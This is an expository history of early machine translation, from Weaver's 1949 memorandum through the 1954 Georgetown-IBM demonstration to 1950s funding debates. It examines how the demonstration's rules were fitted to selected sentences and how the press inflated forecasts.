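# The rise and fall of early machine translation, and its lessons for claims about AI progress

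## How machine translation was first proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Machine translation (MT) is the use of a computer to turn text in one language, the source, into text in another, the target. Scientists first proposed it in the late 1940s, when hardly any computers existed, calling it "mechanical translation". A public demonstration in New York in 1954 drew American government money into the field. In 1966 a committee advising the funders, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported that it saw no useful machine translation and no prospect of any soon, and most of the funding stopped. Computers eventually learned to translate well, but decades later than the first forecasters predicted.

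### Why translation looked like a job for a computer

Translators were scarce where scientists and governments most wanted them. The logician Bar-Hillel (1951) described two needs in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*. The first was for accurate translations in science, finance and diplomacy, where a shortage of expert bilinguals had caused a "log jam" that he thought might cost research millions of dollars a year. The second was for a fast, rough way for governments to scan the newspapers, journals and propaganda of actual or potential enemies. By then that meant the Soviet Union, and Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that American ignorance of Soviet activity was already a major worry. Yngve (1956), who led machine translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that very few American scientists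 could read Russian.

Leon Dostert, who had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, believed that ordinary translation had no shortage of people, because the workload adjusted to the number of translators (Reynolds, 1954, *The Conference on Mechanical Translation*). He thought a machine could contribute most on specialised material that nobody was translating.

Wartime codebreaking suggested a method for machine translation. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, had heard a story from a colleague who knew Turkish. The colleague wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish, replaced the letters that English lacks, and enciphered the message as a column of five-digit numbers. He gave it to an acquaintance who had a new deciphering technique. The acquaintance knew no Turkish and had not been told what language to expect.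 The next day he returned with a string of letters and thought he had failed, but with the right word breaks and a few corrections, it was the original message. In *Translation*, the memorandum that launched the field in the United States, Weaver (1949) inferred that the patterns codebreakers use are partly independent of language, and that all languages therefore have some properties in common.

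The story supports a weaker claim than that, because the technique only recovered a Turkish text, which a reader still needed Turkish to understand. A cipher also encodes a definite original, whereas a Russian article has no English original to recover.

On 4 March 1947 Weaver proposed machine translation to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who would soon become famous for cybernetics. He wrote that when he looked at an article in Russian, he told himself it was really English "coded in some strange symbols". He would be satisfied if the method worked only for scientific texts and the results were inelegant but intelligible. Wiener answered that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for a mechanical scheme to be very hopeful. He also thought that Basic English, a reduced vocabulary, relied too heavily on words like "get". Weaver replied that 2,000 words, plus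 every two-word combination of them, came to about four million entries, which he did not think was a formidable number for a modern computer. His reply addressed storage but not Wiener's doubt about meaning.

Two days after the first letter, Weaver met Andrew Booth, a British crystallographer who wanted American money for a computer at the University of London. Hutchins (1997), in *Fifty Years of the Computer and Translation*, explains that non-numerical uses were more likely to attract funding, and that Weaver suggested translation. (Booth later dated the conversation to 1946, but Hutchins found no document to support this.) In February 1948 Booth told the Foundation that a machine of the planned type could translate without any change to its design. Booth (1959) recalled that he had no digital computer available until 1951, so the work consisted only of ideas until then.

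### Looking up words one at a time

Booth's collaborator was Richard Richens, a plant geneticist who had been storing information on punched cards. They planned to mechanise a dictionary, but a dictionary lists "run" while a text may contain "running". The machine would therefore look for the whole word first. If it found nothing, it would drop the last letter and try again until what remained matched an entry. It would then look up the discarded letters in a separate list of endings. "Running" would become "run" plus "ning", so one stored stem could serve for many forms.

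They tried the method by hand and with punched-card machinery on several languages. *First Steps in Mechanical Translation* (Hutchins, 1997) reprints one French sentence that begins *Il n'est pas étonnant de constater que*, "It is not surprising to find that". The output begins "v not is not/step astonish v of establish v that/which?" Here *v* marks an element left untranslated and a slash separates alternatives. Booth (1957) called the results satisfactory, "considering the crudeness of the methods".

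That line shows most of what goes wrong with word-for-word translation. *Pas* can mean "not" or "step", and a dictionary alone can't determine which is meant. The endings of *étonnant* and *constater* are removed correctly but then ignored, so the reader has to guess how "astonish" and "establish" fit the sentence. Word-for-word translation also keeps the original word order, a fault that is hard to see here because French word order is close to English. Max Zeldner illustrated it with Hebrew in a letter to the New York Herald Tribune in June 1949, writing that the 23rd Psalm would come out as "Lord my shepherd no I will lack".

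The ambiguities of individual words also multiply across a sentence. Bar-Hillel took a German sentence of 25 words and allowed each word only two English equivalents, which gives 2^25, or about 33.5 million, possible English sentences. Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, despaired of anyone picking the right one from the output and proposed that a person mark up the source text beforehand. Bar-Hillel thought the task far easier than the number suggests, because a neighbouring word usually settles the choice. He said he had found it rather easy when he tried it on a sample of output. But the sample represented the output of a hypothetical machine that had already removed the grammatical ambiguities and put the words into English order, and nobody knew how to build such a machine.

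### What Weaver proposed

Weaver sent his memorandum to some 30 acquaintances in July 1949, according to *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (Hutchins, 1999). The memorandum suggested four ways to go beyond word-for-word lookup.

Weaver first considered how context settles a word's meaning. A reader who sees a page through a slit one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". Widening the slit to show *N* words on either side makes the meaning clear if *N* is large enough. The practical question was how small *N* could be. A machine could not store every possible phrase of 2*N* + 1 words, because with a vocabulary of 2,000 and *N* equal to 2, there are 2,000^5, or 32 quadrillion, sequences. Weaver hoped that some less demanding use of nearby words would be enough. He assumed that the clue to a word's meaning lies in the words around it. Bar-Hillel's best-known attack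 on the field, in 1960, concerned sentences where the clue lies in knowledge of the world.

Early evidence was encouraging. In 1950 Abraham Kaplan at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, studied ambiguous words and concluded that the most practical context was one word on each side, or two if one of the neighbours was an article, preposition or conjunction. But his texts were mathematical, and Weaver had already identified mathematics as probably the easiest case, where *N* might be zero.

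Weaver's appeal to logic was weaker. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that a machine with a certain kind of feedback loop could deduce any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver argued that translation is "at least formally solvable" so far as written language is logical. He set aside style and emotion, which he did not think logical. But the theorem assumes that the premises are given, and it provides no procedure for extracting them from a Russian sentence, even one in a chemistry paper.

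Weaver returned to the analogy with codes more carefully, drawing on Claude Shannon's new mathematical theory of communication. He suggested that if a Chinese book is an English book in a "Chinese code", methods for solving ciphers might already be methods for translating. This assumed that the two tasks are alike in the relevant ways, and Hutchins's *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* says that researchers soon dropped cryptography as irrelevant. The statistical thinking that came with it lasted longer. Weaver wrote that "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, but that a process with a known percentage of error was almost surely attainable.

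Weaver had most hope for translating through a basis common to all languages. He pictured people in tall closed towers, shouting to one another with little success, above an open basement where they could talk easily. A translator might similarly go down from Chinese to a universal language and come up in Arabic. This required that such a language exist and that linguists describe it well enough for a machine to use. Weaver called the language "as yet undiscovered" and expected a tremendous amount of work before any mechanisation could begin, but he gave no dates.

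### The field in June 1952

MIT hired Bar-Hillel in 1951 to find out what machine translation could achieve. He visited the few American groups working on it and concluded that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future. He still thought the research was worth continuing, because a person and a machine could divide the work and a less ambitious goal was still worthwhile.

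Bar-Hillel was sceptical of word counts. About 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90 percent of an average German text, but he pointed out that the missing words are the rare ones, which carry the most information and are the hardest to guess, so readers could not fill them in as easily as many people supposed. The objection also applies to Weaver's percentage of error, since a text with nine words in ten correct may still fail to convey its main point.

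In June 1952 he organised the first conference on the subject, which eighteen people attended at MIT. Victor Oswald of the University of California, Los Angeles, reported the most hopeful result. He had listed the technical nouns in German papers on brain surgery, and after only four papers his list covered an average of 80 percent of the technical nouns in each new one. Small specialised glossaries might therefore remove much of the ambiguity. His colleague William Bull replied that few subjects are so narrow, and that no method could guarantee to capture a predictable share of a text's content, as opposed to its number of words.

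Hutchins (1997), in *Looking back to 1952*, states that at the time of the first machine translation conference in 1952, nobody had yet programmed a computer to do any kind of translation. Some attendees believed otherwise. Reynolds, an IBM engineer, and Reifler (1952), in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation*, both wrote that Booth's samples came from a computer, but Booth later wrote that the trials were done on punched-card machinery. Reynolds also described translations of German articles by SWAC, a computer in Los Angeles, but by Hutchins's account SWAC never produced any.

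The mood was still confident. Reynolds noticed that engineers, linguists and philosophers each explained the obstacles in their own discipline, and each believed that adequate translation was near if the others did their part. Bar-Hillel told the public session to expect only a "brain-machine partnership". Dostert, who had arrived a sceptic, left calling for an early pilot machine to prove that machine translation was practical. A Department of Defense official said the department would pay for a concrete proposal that led to a demonstration.

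### Terms for judging a translation and a claim

In post-editing, a human corrects the machine's output before anyone uses it. Bar-Hillel believed that a post-editor need not know the source language, which would have eased the shortage of bilinguals. Hutchins notes that experience proved him wrong, because good post-editing requires checking what the author wrote in the original.

One of Bar-Hillel's own examples shows why. The German *es gibt eine Puppe* means "there is a doll". If a dictionary lists enough separate equivalents for *es* and *gibt*, the possible translations will also include "she is a doll", and an editor who has only the English will not notice the error. Intelligibility is how well a translation reads, and fidelity is how well it keeps the meaning of the source. "She is a doll" has high intelligibility but low fidelity. Zeldner's line from the psalm is the opposite case,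 since it is painful to read but keeps most of the meaning.

Reifler's ideal in 1952 was a system that did well on both counts without a human editing the text before or after translation. Bar-Hillel later called this goal fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), meaning unedited machine output as good as an average human translator's. By 1960 he was arguing that it was impossible in principle, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*. A system can fall far short of FAHQT and still be useful to a chemist who wants to know what a Russian paper is about.

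Claims about such systems rest on several kinds of evidence. A demonstration shows a system working on material its makers chose, and proves that something can be done at least once. The engineers at MIT wanted pilot machines for demonstrations that would convince the public and win funds, and the 1954 demonstration in New York used a small set of carefully selected Russian sentences. An evaluation uses material the makers did not choose and scores the output by a stated procedure. In one evaluation described in the ALPAC report, which the National Academies published, readers were 11 percent slower with post-edited machine output than with human translations, and their comprehension was 23 percent lower.

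A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a useful one includes a date. In 1952, Bar-Hillel predicted that a linguist with a few assistants could write machine-ready rules of syntax for any well-described language "within a year or two", so anyone could check the prediction in 1954. His statement about the "foreseeable future" had no date, so there was no particular year in which anyone could show it was wrong.

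In an outside review, people who do not build a technology assess it for those who fund, govern or use it. The standard example is ALPAC, which the American sponsors of MT requested in 1964. Bar-Hillel's survey was almost an outside review, since he never wrote a translation program, but MIT had hired him to promote the field as well as survey it.

Researchers in machine translation promised a great deal in the 1950s. Outside reviewers judged the work a failure in 1966, but decades later computers did much of what the first researchers had promised. What can we learn from this history about when to believe a demonstration, a forecast or a verdict of failure?

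## The 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration and the forecasts built on it

According to *Language Translation by Machine* (Macdonald, 1954), Dostert wanted the pilot machine he had called for in 1952 to end hypothetical disputes. In his own account, which Hutchins quotes, Dostert gave much the same reason for keeping the experiment small. He thought a real trial, "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications", would be more fruitful than trying to solve a vast part of the problem in theory. He also wanted money for research at Georgetown University, where he directed the Institute of Languages and Linguistics. Hutchins thinks this was probably the more important aim.

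Dostert took the idea to Thomas J. Watson, the chairman of IBM and a friend since the 1930s. IBM provided its 701 computer and a mathematician, Peter Sheridan, to program it. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Dostert's institute, worked out the translation rules. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters onto punched cards, and the 701 printed them in English. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), it translated more than sixty sentences, one every six or seven seconds. The computer took up about as much room as a tennis court and cost $500,000. Random errors shut it down twice during the demonstration, according to the New York Herald Tribune's front-page report, *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954).

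### The dictionary and its codes

The system had a dictionary of 250 entries and a program that applied six rules to them. Each entry was a whole Russian word, a stem or an ending, with one or two English equivalents and three numerical codes.

The program first looked up every word in the sentence. If the dictionary did not contain the whole word, the program split it into a stem and an ending, much as Booth and Richens had done. Readers of their output had to work out for themselves how the words fitted together, and Garvin designed the codes so that the program would do this instead.

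Garvin (1967), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, explains how to read the codes. A code that starts with 1 marks a point where the program has to make a decision, and a code that starts with 2 is a cue for a decision about a neighbouring word. In both, the second digit is the number of the rule for that decision. For example, an entry with the code 121 triggers rule 2, which searches the next entry for 221 or 222. Code 221 selects the first English equivalent, and 222 selects the second. Three asterisks mean there is nothing to decide.

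Macdonald printed all six rules, which come down to this:

| Rule | Triggered by | Where the program searches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Preceding word, for 21 | Swaps the two words if it finds the cue |
| 2 | 121 | Following word or ending, for 221 or 222 | Selects the first equivalent for 221, the second for 222 |
| 3 | 131 | Preceding word or stem, for 23 | With the cue, selects the second equivalent; without it, selects the first and reverses the order |
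| 4 | 141 | Preceding word, for 241 or 242 | Selects the first equivalent for 241, the second for 242 |
| 5 | 151 | Following word, for 25 | With the cue, selects the second equivalent; without it, the first |
| 6 | Three asterisks | Nowhere | Copies out the first equivalent |

Each rule could check either the word immediately before or the word immediately after, but not both. In the terms of Weaver's memorandum, which imagined reading a page through a slit, the program's slit extended one word on either side.

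### One sentence through the program

Reporters liked the sentence *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, which the 701 translated as "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc ...". Macdonald printed the codes for this sentence, so readers can follow the program word by word.

*Vyelyichyina* has only one equivalent, "magnitude", and three asterisks as its first code. Rule 6 copies it out.

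*Ugla* has no entry of its own, so the program splits it into the stem *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*, which can be translated as "of". The stem has the code 121, so rule 2 searches the ending for a cue. It finds the code 222 and selects the second equivalent, "angle". The ending also has the code 131, so rule 3 searches backwards for the code 23. Finding none, it selects "of" and puts it before the stem's translation, which gives "of angle".

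*Opryedyelyayetsya* is a whole entry with nothing to decide, and becomes "is determined".

*Otnoshyenyiyem* splits into the stem *otnoshyenyi-* and the ending *-yem*. Russian has no articles, so Garvin gave the stem two equivalents, "relation" and "the relation". The stem's code, 151, triggers rule 5, which searches the following word, *dlyini*, for code 25. The ending of *dlyini* has that code, so the program selects "the relation". The ending *-yem* then triggers rule 3, which finds no code 23 and puts "by" in front, giving "by the relation". The next two words, *dlyini* and *dugi*, become "of length" and "of arc" in the same way.

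The preposition *k* can mean "to" or "for". Rule 2 finds the code 221 on the stem *radyius-* and selects "to". This leaves the ending *-u*, whose first equivalent is also "to". Rule 3 searches backwards again, and this time finds the code 23 on the entry for *k*, so it selects the second equivalent, which is blank. Without the 23, the sentence would have ended "to to radius".

Ubell and other reporters cited the machine's choice between "coal" and "angle" as proof that it could use context. Hutchins points out that these are two separate Russian words, *ugol'* (coal) and *ugol* (angle). In the genitive, the form that means "of", they become *uglya* and *ugla*, so the spelling alone shows which word is meant. Garvin created the only ambiguity by giving both words the same stem in the dictionary.

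A verb in some of the other sentences did test whether the program could choose between translations. *Yavlyayetsya* has many English translations, of which Garvin included "appears" and "constitutes". Rule 4 chose between them by a code on the preceding word. The name "Vladimir" had the code 241, which led to "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The word for "understanding" had 242, which led to "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". Both translations are right, but Russian speakers also use this verb to say what someone's job is. In a sentence stating that Vladimir was the director, the code on his name would still have made the program translate the verb as "appears".

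The cue could come from the wrong noun. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject of the verb is "science". In what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery", the code that selected "constitutes" was on "compounds", which happened to be next to the verb.

### How the sentences and the codes came to fit

Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns, as in "They prepare TNT", "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". IBM explained the preference for technical subjects by saying that technical words have very specialised meanings, so context makes one meaning highly likely. Dostert planned to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field, much as Oswald had suggested after his work on brain surgery, and move on to everyday language later. The release gave "charleyhorse",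 an American word for a muscle cramp, as an example of a word that would have to wait.

The sentences on these subjects avoided most of Russian grammar. Michael Zarechnak, a later member of the Georgetown group whom Hutchins cites, noted that there were no negatives, questions or multi-clause sentences, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Garvin also entered the verbs as whole words, so the program never had to analyse a verb ending.

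Garvin acknowledged in his 1967 account that he had fitted the system to the test sentences. Where the right choice would have required a rule he had not written, he put a translation that suited those sentences into the dictionary. He gave each Russian case ending he included only one English preposition, the one he thought most frequent. Some codes had a single use. For example, the stem *myest-* had the equivalents "place" and "site", and as far as Hutchins can tell, its elaborate coding existed only so that one sentence would begin "Angle of site". Dostert, the project's leader, also conceded in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957) that a number of the operations were ad hoc.

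Outsiders had little chance to notice this, because they saw so few of the sentences. Macdonald printed twelve, and Hutchins found no more than twelve in all the contemporary reports together. Garvin published 49 of the Russian originals in 1967. By combining the various lists, Hutchins arrived at 61 different sentences, which agrees with the press release. (The programmer's own account, Sheridan (1955), *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701*, puts the number at two hundred, and it is not clear why.)

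The few sentences that did appear in print were also a misleading selection. Reporters preferred the ones about thoughts, sergeants and international understanding to the ones about starch, and none of the three that IBM quoted in its release was about chemistry. Hutchins judges that Garvin had made the dictionary entries and codes for these general sentences specifically for the demonstration. The public therefore mostly saw the part of the system that was least likely to work on anything else.

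### What the demonstration established

The published codes show that the program assembled its English from separate entries, at least for the sentence about the angle, so the demonstration was not a fraud. Other researchers complained that such sentences must have been stored whole in the computer's memory, and Hutchins thinks there was some truth in this for the general sentences.

The demonstration was also the first time anyone had translated with a program on a general-purpose computer. The machine was built for arithmetic, so Sheridan had to invent a way of storing letters in it, five to each storage location. The final program had about 2,400 instructions. According to the press release, this was two and a half times as many as it took to simulate the flight of a guided missile.

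Garvin wrote that running the program on the 701 "showed nothing about translation" beyond what the written rules already contained. It did show that a computer could follow them much faster than people could. Before Sheridan began, the linguists had given the Russian sentences, the dictionary cards and the instructions to government officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian. These people produced the right translations, in about five minutes a sentence by Macdonald's account. Their success had already shown that someone could make some of a translator's decisions by following written instructions, without understanding the language.

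Garvin argued that the program would correctly translate any sentence that met its narrow specifications if the words were in the dictionary, and that it was easy to add words that could use the existing codes. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences. Once the dictionary contained the right forms of "gasoline", "coal" and "crude oil", the program could translate sentences about what was made from what, including combinations nobody had typed before. It was therefore more than a list of sixty stored translations, though Hutchins adds that its patterns covered no substantial part even of organic chemistry.

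This is still far from translating a Russian journal. Garvin wrote the entries with the test sentences in front of him and could adjust them until every sentence worked. Because a failure would have led to a new code or a different sentence, sixty correct translations out of sixty don't measure the system's success rate. Someone else would have had to choose the text to estimate how the system would do on other material. Even sixty new sentences written by a visiting chemist, using only the words in the dictionary, would have been an informative test. But Macdonald describes the input as sentences that stayed within the vocabulary and constructions "planned for". Sheridan designed the lookup routine on the assumption that every word of the input was in the dictionary, and almost no published article would have met that condition.

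Adding more words would not have been enough, because the entries interfered with one another. The preposition *k* could be translated as "to" or "for", and *na* as "on" or "for". Both had the code 121, so the program chose between their translations by checking the same position in the following noun's entry. The code 221 there produced "to" after *k* and "on" after *na*, while 222 produced "for" after either. A noun that needed "to" after *k* but "for" after *na* would have required both codes, and an entry had room for only one. Garvin could avoid such conflicts with 250 entries chosen in advance, but thousands of words from real articles would have produced them constantly, and each repair would have required more codes or rules.

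The Georgetown group apparently found this out for itself. Hutchins writes that when the full project started in 1956, its members studied the 1954 coding for a few months and decided to abandon it. Dostert's 1957 report differs slightly, as it mentions several members who were still extending the technique. But by then it was one of several competing approaches, and those members were working on new codes for a single problem, the Russian noun phrase.

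### The forecasts and the caveats

In the best-known forecast, published in the press release, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be "an accomplished fact". The forecast has a date but no criterion for success, so it is unclear whether a rough system for one branch of chemistry would count.

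His colleagues were bolder. Cuthbert Hurd, who ran IBM's side of the project, told the New York Times that the company would now design a special translating machine. According to the newspaper's report, which Hutchins (1994) reprints in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, the machine would be ready in three to five years, and the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic work by then. A month later Sheridan told a reporter that if scientists started at once, they could in three to five years perfect a machine that translated a whole Russian book at a glance. The Globe and Mail ran the story as *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954).

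These dates were based on estimates of how much work remained. Dostert thought that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rule-tags, and Ubell quotes him as saying that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. Sheridan estimated 60 to 100 rules for 60,000 entries. The demonstration used six rules for 250 entries, or about 42 entries per rule. Dostert's figures imply 200 words per rule, and Sheridan's imply at least 600. Both men assumed that the vocabulary could grow much faster than the number of rules.

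There was an argument for the estimate of a hundred rules. IBM said that Garvin had picked the six rules because they had a broader effect than any others the linguists had studied, and a language does have far fewer constructions than words. But nobody could tell from one small system how fast the number of rules would grow, and this system needed only six because its makers had left out the constructions that would have required more. In 1957 Dostert reported that a program to analyse Russian noun and verb endings had come to some 500 statements. A programming statement is smaller than a rule, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but recognising endings was only a small part of what the hundred rules would have had to cover.

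The makers did state the demonstration's limits. In the same release, Dostert emphasised that it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. IBM rated the demonstration "only as a scientific sample". Dostert called it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flight in 1903.

The newspapers repeated this. The New York Times gave the 250-word figure in its second paragraph, then said there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. The Times (1954) of London put both points in one sentence. Kenny's *Robot translates nimbly* (1954), in the Christian Science Monitor, reported Dostert's remark about the book together with his forecast. *The Electronic Translator* (1954), in the Financial Times, mentioned the 250 words and six rules, as well as the hope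 that a multilingual translator for businessmen and scientists would arrive by 1958.

So readers could know how small the system was, yet expectations still rose. One likely reason is that "250 words" sounds like a shortage that more storage and typing would fix. That was optimistic even about storage, since the dictionary took up 6,000 of the 8,192 locations on the computer's magnetic drums, and Sheridan told the press that the 701 could learn only about 500 words. The more serious limit was that the makers had fitted the codes to the sentences, which a bigger memory would not have fixed. Macdonald came close to saying this in the phrase about planned constructions, but the newspapers mostly reported the size of the vocabulary.

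Dostert compared the demonstration with Kitty Hawk to restrain enthusiasm, according to Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, but the comparison did not have that effect. The Wright brothers' first flight was famous for what followed it, and the New York Herald Tribune's editorial writers responded in *Electronic Linguistics* (1954), "look where the airplane has gone in fifty years!" The comparison also assumed that the demonstration was a first step towards general translation, which was still in dispute. Unlike the Wrights' aeroplane, which flew in the same air as every later one, the 701 had only dealt with Russian that its makers had prepared for it.

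Ubell's article made an even more ambitious prediction. It said the machine would eventually translate a Russian passage about a woman who taxies her plane on the apron and then goes home to do housework, and would choose the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins found the prediction in no other newspaper report and suspects that it was Ubell's own. The example is odd because the ambiguity is in the English, while Russian has different words for the two kinds of apron.

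The large number of reports made the evidence look stronger than it was, because many came from one document, IBM's press release. *Electronic Translation* (1954), in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, and *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954), in the Jamestown Post-Journal, a local newspaper, both opened with IBM's text almost word for word. Kenny repeated a version of the release's speed claim of two and a half lines per second. According to Sheridan's technical account, that was how fast the printer could print. The translation itself took several seconds a sentence.

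A few people objected at the time. In a letter to the Herald Tribune, *A Word on Languages* (1954), the linguist Mario Pei complained about the praise for a gadget that showed promise of translating "very, very simple sentences of half a dozen words", a fair description of most of the material. He also asked whether any machine would ever render Shakespeare into the language of Molière, but this was beside the point because Dostert was proposing to translate chemistry. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial, published two days after Kenny's report, was more measured. It noted that a language has several hundred thousand words and questioned whether the translations would sometimes be stiff.

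In October 1955 Ornstein wrote in *Science* that the publicity had wrongly created the impression that the problems were largely solved. He thought the time was "still distant" when a machine would translate a Russian scientific book acceptably. But he also called the demonstration "tangible proof that machine translation is possible", and he repeated Dostert's estimate of a hundred rules for 20,000 words without questioning it.

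## Money, working systems and the problem of meaning, 1954 to 1963

Spending on machine translation rose after the publicity. Bar-Hillel (1960) reported in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that the world had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in the field in June 1952, and that they spent little more than $10,000 that year. For 1958 he estimated 200 to 250 full-time researchers and $3 million in spending, about half of it in the United States.

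### Who paid, and why

Most of the American money came from five government agencies. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics, in *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), listed what each had spent and planned to spend:

| Agency | All earlier years | Current year | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $3,400,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,500,000 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $1,063,300 | $325,000 | $490,000 |
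| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | $315,000 | $177,000 | $922,000 (proposed) |
| Army | $109,000 | $170,000 | $225,000 |
| Navy | $50,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Total | $4,937,300 | $2,122,000 | $3,207,000 |

The CIA's early totals understate its importance. It had taken an interest in 1951, before any other agency, and it passed money through the NSF, including $305,000 of the $411,000 the NSF granted to Georgetown. The agency wanted a usable product soon, even if its translations were far from perfect, and was content to leave better results to longer research.

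Its witness told the committee that about 780 million words of Soviet scientific writing were available each year, and that Americans translated 53 million of them, or about 7 percent. A human translator averaged no more than 2,600 words a day, while a computer could produce between 3,000 and 50,000 an hour. He also expected machine output to be more accurate because it would be uniform, but a program can also repeat the same mistake every time.

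Machine translation could be faster than human translation and still cost more. Bar-Hillel cited a 1959 Harvard thesis by Giuliano, whose group could produce word-for-word translations on a UNIVAC II computer at 25 words a minute, about six times as fast as an expert translator. But computer time cost 100 times as much as the translator's time, so each word cost roughly seventeen times as much, not counting the cost of turning the output into readable English.

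ALPAC later put federal spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at some $20 million over ten years, and other people have often repeated the figure. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, went through the committee's Appendix 16 and concluded that American research on machine translation itself may have received only $12 million to $13 million. The appendix includes:

- $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's research at the University of Pennsylvania, which even then people did not regard as directly related to machine translation
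- $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England
- $59,000 for ALPAC itself
- $35,033 for three conferences

These items add up to less than $1.6 million, so most of the correction has to come from elsewhere. The appendix also gives a total of $11,906,600 from the Air Force, Navy and Army without naming the recipients. Hutchins thinks perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's share went on computer equipment, and the House committee's list of Air Force contracts makes that plausible. Of the roughly $3 million on that list, IBM received $1,767,000 for a system built around a new memory device, and Baird-Atomic received $381,000 for a machine to read printed Russian.

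### The Soviet programme

The American demonstration of 1954 helped start Soviet research, which American witnesses later cited as a reason for spending more. Soviet scientists studied the published accounts, began work in January 1955 and translated a scientific text from English on their BESM computer before the end of the year. A conference in Moscow in May 1958 drew 347 people from 79 institutions.

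The CIA's witness told the House committee that the Soviet programme was considerably larger than the American one and strong in theory, but short of computer time. Dostert thought this understated the Soviet programme. He said 700 to 1,000 specialists were working on about 50 languages, and that some of their systems were already operating. The committee wrote that more than 80 Soviet institutions had programmes.

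Bar-Hillel was less impressed. He pointed out that an institution could send someone to a conference without doing any research, and he counted only about ten active groups. He relied on translations and on a colleague's account of a visit to Moscow, so he may have missed some work. He found mostly rudimentary programs for perhaps thirty language pairs, and judged the field to be in much the same state in both countries.

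Soviet researchers had many languages to cover, so they liked the idea of translating through an intermediate language, much as Weaver had imagined people meeting in a common basement. Direct translation among *n* languages takes *n*(*n* − 1) programs, which is 90 for ten languages. With an intermediate language, each of the ten needs only one program into it and one out of it, for a total of 20. Bar-Hillel replied that using one of the ten languages, such as Russian, as the intermediate would take only 18. The arithmetic therefore gave no reason to invent a new language. He knew of only anecdotal evidence on whether a text would survive being translated twice.

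### What researchers told Congress

The House committee heard four days of testimony in May 1960, and the witnesses disagreed about how good machine translations were and how good they had to be. Yngve (1960), in *Mechanical Translation Research*, said he knew of no existing or proposed system that could compete with human translators in the next few years. He distrusted percentages but said that, if pressed, he would put the accuracy then attainable below 50 percent.

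Prospective customers often said that 95 percent would be enough. Yngve asked whether they would accept a bank that credited the right account 95 percent of the time. He then imagined a post office that sent letters addressed to "Washington" to Washington, D.C., if they were posted east of the Mississippi, and to Washington State if they were posted west of it. This rule could score well overall while misdirecting every letter meant for the towns called Washington in Georgia, Iowa and several other states, because those towns receive too few letters to affect the error rate. Yngve saw some indication that translation errors would likewise be concentrated in a paper's new material, which its readers most needed.

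Anthony Oettinger, who led the Harvard group, warned that readers would trust mistranslations if the English was good. A programmer could get smooth English at once by storing only one English equivalent for each Russian word. The program would then not have to choose between translations, but it would still make mistakes.

The witnesses also argued about post-editing. Dostert said that every translation service he had known revised the work of its human translators, so revising a machine's work was no disgrace. Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards doubted that a conscientious post-editor would be faster than a translator. Burton Adkinson of the NSF had seen no convincing evidence that editing machine output was better than ordinary translation. He wanted someone to measure the quality of the output and the effort of correcting it before anyone drew conclusions.

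The committee called the research "a must" and judged its funding sufficient. It also supported Georgetown's plan to start producing post-edited translations on a limited scale. It conceded that nobody had enough data to assess the value of such translations, and gave this as a reason to produce some and collect comments from users. But comments from readers who knew no Russian could not replace the measurements Adkinson wanted.

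Dostert proposed a national institute of language science with a budget of about $15 million a year, seven times what the five agencies were then spending on machine translation. The committee thought the idea had considerable merit. By the end of that budget year, the agencies had spent about $7 million in all. If ALPAC counted similarly, the agencies spent nearly twice as much in the few years after the hearings as in all the years before.

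### Quick systems and basic research

Researchers had split into two camps, which Hutchins says were known at the time as "brute-force" and "perfectionist". The brute-force groups wanted crude but useful translations soon. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, for example, derived a dictionary and rules from a sample of about 30,000 words of Russian, tried them on a new sample, corrected whatever failed, and repeated the cycle. Reifler's group in Seattle put most of its effort into an enormous dictionary. To avoid analysing context, the group looked for English "cover terms" vague enough to suit most senses of a Russian word.

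The perfectionists thought that good translation required a much better account of language. At MIT, Yngve's group divided translation into three steps. A program would work out the grammatical structure of the source sentence, convert it into a corresponding English structure, and then build an English sentence from it. Each step needed its own rules, and Yngve expected the descriptions of grammar alone to take linguists many more years.

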